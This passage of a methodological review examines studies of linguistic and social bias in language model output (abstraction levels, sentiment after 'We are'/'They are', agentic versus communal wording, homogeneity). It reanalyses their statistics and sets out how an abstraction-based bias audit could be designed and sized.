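| Sentence | Label under the FRANZ rules | LCM level |
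|---|---|---|
| "Koreans take off their shoes indoors" | Generalising | 1 |
| "Many Koreans take off their shoes indoors" | Non-generalising | 1 |
| "Koreans are polite" | Generalising | 4 |
| "My Korean landlord is polite" | Non-generalising | 4 |

FRANZ can detect generic statements that an abstraction score misses, but it doesn't detect trait words about individuals or measure whether a generalisation is flattering. Someone who asks what visitors should do at the door of a Korean home, for example, will probably welcome a generalisation about Korean custom.

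The judge found generalisations in at most 15% of any model's responses. Ministral generalised most often, followed by Gemma and then Llama. Pawar and colleagues compared the models separately on the three most common topics for each country, and this order was statistically significant in 19 of the 21 comparisons. The exceptions were Korean food and drink, where Llama and Ministral were level and Gemma was lowest, and Turkish technology, where the models did not differ reliably.

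Comparisons between countries are much less informative because the questions differ. More than a third of the questions from Chinese forums were about language, while the most common topic in the Korean forums was food and drink. A question about Chinese grammar gives a model little reason to generalise about Chinese people. The forums are also only roughly matched to countries. The Indian set includes IndianCountry, a forum for Native Americans, and the American set includes one named after the Copa América, a South American football tournament. A higher rate for one country would therefore not show that a model stereotypes its people more.

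### How the judge's errors affect the rates

Two people checked the judge's labels on 150 responses. They accepted 71% of the "generalizing" labels and at least 98% of the "non-generalizing" ones. If r is the share of responses that the judge labels as generalising, and m is the share of the remaining responses in which it misses a generalisation, then:

true rate = 0.71 × r + m × (1 − r), with m between 0 and 0.02

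The table applies this formula to the 15% maximum and to three lower rates chosen for illustration.

| Labelled as generalising | Correctly labelled | Missed, at most | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10.7% | 1.7% | 10.7% to 12.4% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 1.8% | 7.1% to 8.9% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 1.9% | 3.6% to 5.5% |
| 2% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.4% to 3.4% |

The judge therefore overstates high rates, but when the reported rate is below about 6.5%, the true rate could be higher. Missed cases matter more at low rates because the judge labels many more responses as non-generalising.

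The 71% figure is uncertain. If the judge labelled no more than 15% of the checked responses as generalising, the figure is based on at most about 22 responses, and its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 50% to 86%. The annotators also saw the judge's label before deciding whether it was correct, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

The annotators also had different instructions from the judge. They were told to count a response as generalising if a sentence met any one of three criteria, one of which was the presence of a group label such as a nationality. Taken literally, this would make "I ate at a Korean restaurant" a generalisation. The annotators probably did not take it literally, since they accepted nearly all the "non-generalizing" labels, but it is unclear which definition they used.

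All 150 responses came from Llama, so the check does not show whether the judge was equally accurate for Gemma and Ministral. If it was, correcting the rates would leave the models in the same order. If its accuracy differed, the order could change. For example, if the judge labelled 12% of one model's responses as generalising and 60% of those labels were correct, while it labelled 10% of another's and 80% were correct, the true rates would be 7.2% and 8%, ignoring missed cases.

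Length could also affect the ranking, because the judge flags a whole response if it contains even one generalisation. If every sentence had a 1% chance of containing one, the judge would flag about 10% of ten-sentence responses and 18% of twenty-sentence responses. A fairer comparison would count generalisations per sentence.

### Writing as an insider

FRANZ also examines whether models adopt an in-group when nobody assigns them one. A second judge, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled each response as written by an insider, who might say "we" and refer to shared experience, or by an outsider, who describes the group as "they". The models mostly wrote as outsiders, although Ministral had an 11% higher tendency to write as an insider than the other two.

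Pawar and colleagues then tested whether one feature made another more likely, using the difference between two probabilities:

Δ = P(second feature present | first feature present) − P(second feature present | first feature absent)

In most cases, responses written from an insider's perspective were about as likely to use generalising language as other responses (Δ close to zero). Ministral had high rates of both, but its insider responses were not especially likely to generalise. Insider responses were, however, more likely to sound empathetic, emotional or validating.

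The near-zero result is not evidence against the linguistic intergroup bias (LIB), because opposite effects for praise and criticism could cancel out, as in the correlations for congressional tweets. To test for the bias, the judge would have to label each generalisation as favourable or unfavourable.

### Sentiment after "We are" and "They are"

Hu and colleagues set the in-group through the prompt by having each model complete 2,000 sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". Their study drew on earlier research on the LIB but measured sentiment instead of abstraction, using a classifier that labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. The preprint covered 56 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Gemma (2024), and the final version covered 77.

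The researchers applied the same method to human-written sentences from web text. They also trained some models further on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the two openings.

| Text | Odds of a positive sentence: "We are" compared with "They are" | Odds of a negative sentence: "They are" compared with "We are" |
|---|---|---|
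| Web text by people | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Models that simply continued the opening | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models, original | 1.86 | 1.82 |
| The same models after training on partisan tweets | 4.61 | 6.50 |

The preprint describes an odds ratio of 1.93 as "93% more likely", which overstates the difference. If 40% of "They are" sentences were positive, an odds ratio of 1.93 would mean that 56% of "We are" sentences were positive.

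The training data helps to explain this favouritism. When Hu and colleagues removed all positive "We are" sentences and negative "They are" sentences from the tweets before training a small GPT-2 model on them, the model's bias stayed close to or below its original level. Models given further training to follow instructions were less hostile to "them" than comparable models without it, but did not reliably differ in how much they favoured "us".

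The sentiment gap may partly reflect how people use the two pronouns in ordinary text. Companies and clubs often introduce themselves with "We are", as in a GPT-2 completion that began "We are a group of talented young people". "They are" can refer to shoes or planets, which are not out-groups. The researchers adjusted for sentence length and variety of vocabulary, but this does not remove differences in topic.

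Sentiment also misses the distinction the LCM was designed to capture. "We are winning" describes something in progress, while "We are winners" attributes a lasting quality, but a sentiment classifier would probably label both positive. Human coders could assign LCM levels to these completions, although the opening "We are" limits the choice of words. State verbs sound wrong in the progressive, so few completions would have a main verb at level 3. The results therefore show that the completions are more positive about "us", but not that they describe "our" good behaviour more abstractly.

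### Agentic and communal language

Two descriptions can be equally positive but praise different qualities. Agentic language presents someone as taking the initiative, influencing others or speaking assertively, while communal language presents them as caring, helpful or good at maintaining relationships. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) measured both kinds of language in biographies, reference letters and reviews of professors.

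The researchers used 5,400 prompts that varied the person's gender, race and name, along with details such as occupation. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all from 2023 or 2024. A classifier labelled each sentence as agentic or communal, and the researchers subtracted the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. A letter with 60% agentic and 40% communal sentences scores 20.

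The models' texts about men were more agentic than those about women. In reviews by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, Black professors had the lowest agency scores of any racial group, and Black women's were especially low. Wan and Chang measured the bias as the variance of the scores across groups:

| Model | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined | Average | Average when told to avoid bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
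| GPT-3.5 | 34.62 | 25.05 | 43.54 | 34.40 | 35.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.99 | 28.74 | 56.71 | 45.81 | 57.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.11 | 46.20 | 74.11 | 56.81 | 34.02 |

These numbers are hard to interpret because variance is in squared units. The gender variance for GPT-3.5's reference letters was 43.56. If this is the usual sample variance, men's and women's scores differed by about √(2 × 43.56) = 9.3 points. Changing a sentence from communal to agentic raises one percentage and lowers the other, so the share of agentic sentences differed by about half as much, 4.7 percentage points, or roughly one sentence in a letter of twenty.

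The researchers also conclude that bias is remarkably high for combinations of gender and race, but most of this follows from the arithmetic. The variance across eight combinations of two genders and four racial groups includes both the gender gap and the race gap. In GPT-3.5's biographies, the separate variances were 38.06 for gender and 47.79 for race. Simply adding the two gaps would give the combinations a variance of:

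8/7 × (38.06/2 + 47.79 × 3/4) = 62.7

The reported value is 66.31. Across all nine combinations of model and text type, the same calculation accounts for about 94% of the reported total. Black women can still have the lowest scores, but the figures show little sign of a large bias beyond the sum of the two gaps.

Telling the models to avoid bias had inconsistent effects. The average variance rose in five of the nine pairings and fell in the other four. Llama 3's reviews of professors improved most, with variance falling from 92.94 to 14.06, while the variance in Mistral's rose from 49.36 to 79.40. Wan and Chang correctly warn that such instructions can increase bias, but the variance averaged over all three models fell slightly, from 45.7 to 42.2.

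The researchers also report that the models were more gender-biased than people. The comparison for reference letters does not support this, because the letters used as the baseline were also written by language models, from detailed biographies. The researchers had found no large public collection of letters by people. The comparisons for the other texts are better but imperfect, because people were describing real careers and teachers, whereas the models had little more than a name, a gender, a race and an occupation or department.

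The classifier may be less accurate in practice than in testing. GPT-3.5 produced the training and test sentences by rewriting lines from biographies in an agentic and a communal version. Two people checked the labels, and the researchers removed ambiguous sentences. The classifier labelled 91.69% of the test sentences correctly, but ordinary biographies also contain sentences that are neither agentic nor communal, such as "He was born in Leeds".

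### One pair of sentences under three measures

Wan and Chang illustrate their method with two sentences from generated biographies of athletes. In one, a man has "completed multiple marathons", is always "pushing himself to the limit" and is "striving for personal improvement". In the other, a woman "enjoys sharing her love for dance" and "finds great joy in helping others".

The man's three main verbs, "completed", "pushing" and "striving", are all interpretive action verbs here, so his sentence has an abstraction score of 2.0. The woman's "sharing" and "helping" are also interpretive action verbs, but "enjoys" and "finds great joy" describe mental states, so her score is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2)/4 = 2.5.

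| Measure | Man | Woman | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Positive | Positive | No difference |
| Agency | Agentic | Communal | In the man's favour |
| Abstraction score | 2.0 | 2.5 | In the woman's favour, since both sentences are praise |

The measures disagree because they measure different things. The sentiment label shows that both people come across well, and the agency label shows what kind of person each seems to be. The abstraction score suggests that the woman's good qualities are slightly more general, but this isn't much of an advantage if an employer wants someone who takes the initiative. The LCM result also depends on how the words are coded. Counting "love" as a noun would raise the woman's score to 3.0, while "always" makes the man's effort sound habitual but doesn't change his score.

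### What a verb implies about each person

Connotation frames are a more detailed way to code verbs. *Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2016) records what a verb suggests about the person who acts and the person or thing acted on, including the writer's attitude to each and whether the event benefits or harms them. *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap and colleagues, 2017) adds power, which is whether one of the two has authority over the other, and agency, which is how much control the person acting has.

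"She begged him for the keys" and "She ordered him to hand over the keys" have the same LCM level because both use an interpretive action verb. Their connotation frames differ because "begged" implies that he has the power and "ordered" implies that she does. For "She pushed him", the connotation frame would include harm to him and probably some of the writer's sympathy for him, whereas the LCM would record only a concrete act.

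Most studies that use lists of agentic verbs have examined text written by people. *PowerTransformer* (Ma and colleagues, 2020) used connotation frames with a language model to rewrite sentences with more or less agency, not to audit the model's default output. Wan and Chang tested a simpler, related method that looks for words from lists of agentic and communal terms. It classified only 46.65% of their sentences correctly, no better than guessing between two equally common classes. Such a method cannot classify a sentence that contains none of the listed words, as happened with both athletes.

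Connotation frames could still work despite this result, since they cover more than agency and the test used different word lists. But they have a similar weakness if a program simply looks up each verb, because it could score "She ordered a coffee" as giving her power over someone.

### Describing a group's members as alike

A model can also stereotype a group by describing all its members in much the same way. Psychologists have found that people tend to see out-groups and less powerful groups as more uniform than their own or dominant groups. To test ChatGPT for this tendency, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, had it write many texts about men and women from four American racial and ethnic groups. They then used another language model to convert the texts into lists of numbers and calculated how similar the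 texts were.

ChatGPT's texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than its texts about white Americans. Its texts about women were also slightly more alike than its texts about men.

Uniformity is a property of a collection of texts, while abstraction can be measured in a single text. A model might describe every member of a group in concrete detail and still portray them all alike, as in thirty accounts of a woman who "cooked dinner for her family". Thirty texts that each used a different trait adjective would be abstract but varied.

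The finding may depend on how researchers measure similarity. Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias*, had GPT-4 supply single words or short expressions and compared their variety without converting them into numbers. The bias varied greatly between situations and prompts. They suggest that some of the earlier effect may have come from the models that measured similarity rather than the model that wrote the texts.

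## What an audit based on abstraction could infer

The cartoon experiments ruled out differences in behaviour by having people describe the same acts performed by members of different groups. An auditor can do the same with a language model and collect far more descriptions than volunteers would write. But some of the conclusions people could draw from a difference in abstraction need evidence beyond the descriptions.

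### Designing the audit

An audit could have seven steps:

1. Write many everyday scenes, each with one desirable and one undesirable act by the same person, using only words that report what happened.
2. Make a version of each scene for every group, changing nothing except the group.
3. Have the model describe the person's behaviour in two or three sentences, with free choice of wording.
4. Replace group names, pronouns and similar clues with neutral placeholders, so that coders can't tell which group a description is about.
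5. Code only the words that describe the person or what the person did.
6. Calculate the bias index for each group and the two-group contrast.
7. Have people code a random sample of the descriptions of each group, and compare their scores with the automated ones.

Suppose in one scene a colleague holds the lift for a courier and later leaves dirty cups in the office sink. The model writes "She is considerate, but she left some cups in the sink" when the colleague is Dutch, and "She held the lift for a courier, but she is messy" when she is Polish. On the four-level scale, the bias index is 4 − 1 = 3 for the Dutch colleague and 1 − 4 = −3 for the Polish one, so the contrast is 6. A single pair is weak evidence, because the model might do the opposite next time. The average contrast over many scenes would be much smaller.

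Because every scene includes both acts, the auditor can calculate a bias index for each description. If the model leaves out the dirty cups, the auditor should record an omission rather than score the missing side as zero. The auditor should also report how often the model omits bad behaviour for each group. A model that omits it more often for Dutch than for Polish colleagues is treating them differently, even if the remaining descriptions are equally abstract.

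Some of the acts should be typical of a group and others untypical, as in the Italian regional experiments, so that the audit can also detect the linguistic expectancy bias (LEB). To detect it, the auditor needs to measure the model's expectations in separate conversations, for example by having it choose which of two people is more likely to have done a given act.

A model may copy the verbs of a written scene. The palio participants saw drawings, so they had no verbs to copy. Many current models accept images, so an auditor could show them two versions of a drawing that differ only in the team's colours.

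The way a prompt identifies the group can also affect how much bias an audit finds. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports more bias when the prompt called someone a dialect speaker than when it contained text in dialect. Earlier research on other demographic groups had suggested the opposite. An auditor should therefore test both explicit labels and indirect cues, such as names.

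People need to read some of the descriptions because, as *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* argues, programs that count word classes ignore the sentence, text and genre in which a word appears. Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, offer a way to choose which ones to read. They generate contrasting texts about different groups and look for expressions that are unusually common for one group. An expression that appears in 6% of all descriptions but 9% of those about one group is 1.5 times as common there as it would be if it were unrelated to the group. Experts then judge the passages that contain the most of these expressions. This method could find differences that the LCM levels don't capture, such as more frequent mentions of hardship for one group.

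### What takes the place of an in-group

A test for the linguistic intergroup bias (LIB) needs an in-group, which the auditor can supply with a persona prompt. *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) had five models complete "We are" and "They are" sentences, both without a persona and as an American conservative or liberal. GPT-4.1 scored the sentences for favouritism and hostility. Without a persona, all five models showed favouritism towards "us" and four showed hostility towards "them". Both personas increased the overall bias. The conservative persona showed more hostility to outsiders, and the liberal persona showed more solidarity with its own group.

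These results show how the models write when playing a conservative or a liberal, which may simply reflect how such people write or how others portray them. Prama and colleagues define "bias" as output that would plausibly express favouritism or hostility if a person had written it.

Personas can also reverse a result. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) examined what models associate with a variety of Dutch that developed among young people of different ethnic backgrounds. Qwen3-30B showed the opposite of the stereotype for five of six attributes, while the other models had fairly strong stereotypical associations overall. The reversal probably came from prompts that told Qwen3-30B to answer as a member of the group, since its answers to the other prompts were neutral. An audit that uses personas therefore has to report results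 for each persona separately.

A "we" prompt is a lighter way to create an in-group. The auditor could describe the person in the scene as "someone on our team" or "someone on the other team". If the teams have no history and neutral names, stereotypes about them can't explain a difference in wording. But the model may still have learned how people usually write about "our team", so the result would not show that it is loyal to the team.

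An auditor who only wants to compare groups does not need an in-group. Comparing descriptions of Dutch and Polish colleagues shows whether the wording favours one of them, and the prompts resemble what users actually type. The auditor should call the result "linguistic bias" rather than an LIB. Collins and Boyd suggest this broader term for cases where the process behind a text can't be inferred from it.

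Comparing many groups can produce false positives. Ten groups make 45 pairs, and even if the model treated all the groups alike, about two pairs would differ significantly by chance at the usual 5% level. The auditor should choose the important pairs in advance or use a stricter threshold.

### How many descriptions the audit needs

Suppose the true difference between two groups' bias indices is 0.3 standard deviations. The index had a standard deviation of 1.89 in Collins and Boyd's human-coded texts, so the difference would be about 0.57 points. This difference is smaller than the effect of reading a flattering instead of an unflattering account, which was about half a standard deviation.

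The number of descriptions needed for each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.3 × r)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning four out of five such audits would detect the difference. The coder's accuracy, r, is the correlation between the coder's scores and the true ones. Random coding errors spread the scores out, so the same difference becomes a smaller fraction of their standard deviation. With r = 0.46, for example, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations shrinks to 0.3 × 0.46 = 0.14.

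| Coder | Correlation with true scores | Descriptions needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | about 175 |
| Hypothetical good coder | 0.8 | about 270 |
| Best autoLIB pipeline | 0.46 | about 820 |
| Weakest autoLIB pipeline | 0.354 | about 1,390 |

The calculation assumes that coding errors are random and equal across groups. It also treats the pipelines' correlations with hand coding as correlations with the truth, which slightly understates their accuracy because human coders make mistakes too. But the pipelines may be less accurate on a chatbot's prose than on the students' texts used to test them.

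The descriptions also need to come from many scenes. An auditor who ran the scene with the dirty cups 820 times would get a precise result for that scene but would learn little about how the model describes other behaviour.

Comparing the two groups scene by scene reduces the number of descriptions needed, but not by much if the coding is poor. If the true indices of matched descriptions have a correlation of 0.5, a perfect coder would need about 87 descriptions per group instead of 175. A coder with r = 0.46 would need about 740 instead of about 820, because most of the variation would be random coding error, which matching does not remove.

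An auditor can easily generate 1,390 descriptions of each group, but checking that the coder treats the groups equally is harder. For the pipeline that combined VADER with the LCM dictionary, the published figures imply that the gap between automated and hand-coded indices had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. With 100 hand-coded descriptions per group, the auditor could estimate the difference in average coding error only to within about 0.58 points, which is as large as the difference the audit is meant to detect. Detecting a coding bias of 0.57 points with 80% power would take about 210 hand-coded descriptions per group, more than the 175 needed to do the whole audit by hand.

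A better use of the hand-coded sample is to correct the automated scores. The auditor can estimate how the two kinds of score are related in each group, then use this relationship to predict the average hand-coded score for all the descriptions. This works even if the pipeline makes different errors for different groups. With 2,000 automated scores per group, a pipeline whose scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the hand-coded ones would reduce the hand coding from 175 descriptions per group to about 140, and a correlation of 0.8 would reduce it to about 66. The existing pipelines would therefore save little hand coding in an audit that did not assume their errors were the same for every group.

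### Errors that more descriptions do not remove

Random errors average out over enough descriptions, but systematic errors do not. If a coder scores one group's index 0.2 points too high, a million descriptions will give a precise estimate that is still 0.2 points too high. Sentiment tools, gendered vocabulary and the usual style of model prose can cause systematic errors.

Ungless, Ross and Belle (2023), in *Potential Pitfalls With Automatic Sentiment Analysis*, tested whether sentiment tools respond to the names of groups. They combined 30 identity terms with templates such as "I saw this bisexual woman" to make 29,472 sentences, then scored them with six tools. Matched sentences differed only in the words for the person, so their scores should have been the same.

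The sentiment tools scored sentences about different groups differently, and the direction of the error depended on the tool. Google's tool gave sentences about queer people higher scores than sentences about other people (−0.218 against −0.246, on a scale from −1 to 1), but scored queer women lower than queer men. IBM's tool gave lower scores to sentences about transgender men and women (−0.510) than to sentences that did not mention whether someone was transgender (−0.422). LIWC gave lower scores to longer sentences, which put groups with longer names at a disadvantage. VADER and AFINN, which rely on word lists, counted "straight", "loving" and "spirit" as positive, even in "same gender loving" and "two-spirit", a term for Native American third-gender identities.

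Such errors can create a false contrast between groups. Suppose a description has two positive sentences with an average abstraction of 3.2 and two critical ones, "He is rude" (4.0) and "He kept her waiting" (2.0). The correct index is 3.2 − 3.0 = 0.2. VADER would probably treat "He kept her waiting" as neutral and ignore it, which gives 3.2 − 4.0 = −0.8. But if that sentence began with "The same gender loving man" instead of "He", VADER would probably label it positive. The positive average would then fall to 2.8 and the index to −1.2. The indices for the two groups would differ by 0.4 points even though the model had described the same behaviour in the same way.

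A keyword filter, like the one Collins and Boyd's software package *autoLIB* includes for finding the relevant parts of a text, could make this worse. If the keyword is the group's name, the filter will select the sentences that trigger this error and may miss those that begin with "He" or "She".

Ungless and colleagues recommend testing a sentiment tool for bias before using it. In an audit of matched scenes, the auditor can also remove the cause of the bias by replacing the group's name before scoring. But this can make the score wrong when a word's meaning depends on the group. Ungless and colleagues mention "sickening", which is high praise in some queer communities. Without that context, a tool would score it as criticism.

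Gendered vocabulary causes a different problem. Abstract language tends to be associated with men, but the tendency is weak for single words. The average correlation between concreteness and association with men is −0.085 for single words, compared with −0.252 for phrases. Guilbeault and Desikan also found that the tendency depends on the part of speech. Verbs and adverbs are more abstract and more associated with men than nouns for physical things. Adjectives are also abstract but are not associated with men.

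The direction of the error therefore depends on the measure. A model that used more typically masculine vocabulary for men would use more verbs and fewer nouns for objects. Its descriptions of men would then look more abstract by concreteness ratings but more concrete by the LCM dictionary. Replacing five nouns with five interpretive action verbs in a text with 50 counted words would lower the dictionary score by 5 × (5 − 2)/50 = 0.3. Coding only the words about the person would remove most of this error.

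Models also have a recognisable style. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) compared academic prose by four models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with students' reports and experts' articles written before such models were widely available. The models used more adjectives before nouns and more nominalisations, which are nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "flexibility". A classifier based on 66 stylistic features identified the source of 99.46% of the test texts.

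Some of this difference may come from the task, because the models continued research papers on many subjects while the students analysed one of four datasets. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, kept the content the same by having GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from research papers. The revised passages had longer, more complex words and a less varied vocabulary.

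This noun-heavy style can raise a dictionary score without changing what a text implies about anyone. "She helped her colleagues" scores (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, and "She provided assistance to her colleagues" scores (2 + 5 + 5)/3 = 4.0. A human coder would give both sentences a 2. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that a model describes people by their character more than human writers do.

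The table shows which of these errors the subtractions remove.

| Source of error | Bias index for one group | Two-group contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment tool that is too positive or negative about everyone | Remains | Mostly cancels |
| Sentiment tool that responds to the group's name | Remains | Remains |
| Vocabulary associated with men or women | Cancels if equal in praise and criticism | Cancels if equal in praise and criticism |
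| Adjective-rich and noun-rich prose | Cancels if equal in praise and criticism | Cancels if equal for both groups |

The contrast does not remove the effect of gendered vocabulary if, for example, the model praises men for their reasoning and women for their warmth but criticises both for being late.

Subtraction also can't restore differences between groups that the model's style has hidden. If a model describes nearly everyone with adjectives, almost every description will score close to 4, leaving little room for the groups to differ.

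### Whether the wording differs

An audit can directly support the claim that a model's wording differs between two groups. This requires a contrast, measured across many scenes and corrected with hand-coded samples from both groups, whose confidence interval excludes zero. The result applies to the models and prompts tested, and may change with a new version of the model or a different system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot).

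An audit that finds no significant difference does not show that the groups are treated alike, because it may have been too small to detect a difference. Even if the estimated difference were exactly zero, ruling out a difference larger than 0.1 standard deviations would take about 770 descriptions per group with perfect coding, and about 3,630 with a coder whose scores correlate 0.46 with the truth.

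### Whether readers will infer character from it

The claim that readers will draw conclusions about character needs an experiment on readers. Experiments with human-written text make such an effect plausible, but a model's descriptions may differ from one another less in wording than the versions researchers wrote for those experiments.

A suitable experiment would show readers the descriptions from the audit and vary the group label independently of the wording. Some readers would see the description of the Dutch colleague as the model wrote it, and others would see it with "Dutch" changed to "Polish". The description of the Polish colleague would also appear with both labels. Comparing the two texts under the same label would show the effect of the wording, while comparing the two labels on the same text would show the effect of readers' stereotypes.

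The effect on an average reader could be small. In Collins's experiment, adding a trait adjective moved ratings by 0.73 points towards personality as the cause of the behaviour. If a model added such an adjective to 10% more of its descriptions of one group, the average rating would shift by about 0.07 points. Whether that matters depends on how many people read the descriptions and what they use them for, since a small shift could decide a close choice between two job applicants.

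### Whether the model holds a hidden evaluation

A language model would have a hidden evaluation if it tended to favour or disfavour a group in several kinds of behaviour but did not show this in its answers to direct questions. A difference in abstraction would be one sign of this tendency, but it could also come from an expectation, from phrases in the training text or from an attempt to suit the user. To support the claim that the model has a hidden evaluation, the auditor needs a separate measure that the same evaluation should affect.

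*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a test could work. It covers eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, that appeared largely unbiased on standard tests. For example, when a question about two people didn't give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

Their association test has the model assign each word in a list to one of two groups. In one example, GPT-4 assigned 14 school subjects to "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to girls were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it gave to boys were sciences. The score adds these two shares and subtracts 1:

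association score = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype for every word, and 0 means no association. When GPT-4 assigned eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words to "white" or "black", it gave all the pleasant words to "white" and all the unpleasant ones to "black", for a score of 1.

In their decision test, the model chooses between two people. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. Across the models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes appeared in the associations, and 19 also appeared in the decisions.

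To see whether associations predicted decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do the association and decision tasks in one prompt. In a logistic regression, the coefficient for the association score was 0.986, so a one-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by e^0.986 = 2.68. If a model with a score of 0 made biased decisions half the time, a model with a score of 1 would make them about 73% of the time.

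Part of this relationship may come from putting the tasks in one prompt. A model that has just paired Julia with wedding words may suggest her for the wedding workshop because that fits its earlier answer. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the decision task closely mirrors the association test. An abstraction audit should therefore collect descriptions and decisions in separate conversations and check whether decisions are more biased for pairs of groups with a larger contrast. If the true correlation were 0.4 and the pairs were independent, the audit would need about 47 pairs for 80% power.

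The choice of decision also matters, because someone who assigns Julia to weddings may expect women to know more about weddings without thinking less of women. Another scenario from Bai and colleagues is closer to a test of evaluation. In a drawing competition between a Black and a white preschooler, the model decides which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". Neither child's knowledge or skill gives a reason for the choice. If a model generalised one group's bad behaviour more in the wording audit, and also tended to give that group the unpleasant option in such tasks, an expectation about typical behaviour would be a less convincing explanation.

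Decisions about one person at a time may not reveal the bias. GPT-4 made less biased decisions when it answered yes or no about a single profile than when it chose between two people. In the yes-or-no decisions, it approved of women studying science 91% of the time and women studying humanities 100% of the time. The same might be true of descriptions, in which case scenes with two people would show larger differences in abstraction. The coder would have to code the words about each person separately.

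Associations and decisions do not always change together. Bai and colleagues found that larger models tended to have stronger associations but not more biased decisions. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* found that larger models within a family were usually more biased on both association and decision tasks. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model with a large contrast in abstraction will also make discriminatory decisions.

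Even a strong correlation would not show that one evaluation caused both results. Researchers could test this in a model whose internal workings are public with counterfactual probing, the method used on the congressional tweets. If pushing the model towards favourable text about a group changed both the abstraction of the descriptions and the unrelated decisions, while random pushes did not, that would be good evidence of a shared cause. Bai and colleagues caution that indirect measures do not establish a conscious or unconscious state in a model or a person, and this experiment would not either.
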